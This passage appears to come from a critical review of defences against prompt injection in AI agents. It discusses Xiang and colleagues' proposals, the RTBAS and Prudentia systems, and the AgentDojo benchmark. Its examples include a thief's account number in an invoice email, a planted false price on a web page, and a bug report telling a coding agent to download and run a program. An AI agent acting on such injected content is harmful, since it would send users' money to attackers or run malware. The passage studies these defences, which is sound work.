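Two of their examples resemble the plumber's invoice. In one, a user asks an agent to pay a bill from a particular sender. A rule that the recipient must come from the user's request would block this payment, because the details may be in the email. In the other, a user asks the agent to pay Joe back for some flowers, and the agent looks up the price online. The same rule would allow this payment because the user named Joe, even if someone had planted a false price on the web page.

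Xiang and colleagues conclude that permissions sometimes have to change as the agent learns more. In the invoice example, however, the structured record would contain the thief's account number, just as the email did.

RTBAS and Prudentia achieved their main results on AgentDojo, which has been criticised because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or permissions along the way, and because its attacks do not adapt to the defence. On tasks that require more of these changes, Prudentia would probably have to read more untrusted text and ask the user for approval more often, so the low number of requests it made on AgentDojo may not carry over.

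Xiang and colleagues propose leaving ambiguous cases to people, but these cases raise two different kinds of question. If a user asks for a summary of all "urgent" emails, only the user can say what counts as urgent. In another example, a coding agent investigates a bug report containing an instruction to download and run a program, which may be malicious. The user may not know whether the program is safe. Xiang and colleagues note that human developers make the same mistake when they follow instructions from untrusted sources. Asking is useful in this case only if the person checks where the program came from, or if the organisation has a rule about such downloads.

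The proposal also requires the system to recognise that a case is ambiguous, which most of the models in *Ambig-SWE* did poorly. If the system misses the ambiguity, the user never learns that there was a decision to make. Xiang and colleagues suggest asking questions at the start of a task to avoid interruptions later. That would work for asking what the user means by "urgent", but the agent can't ask about the account number on an invoice until it has opened the mail.
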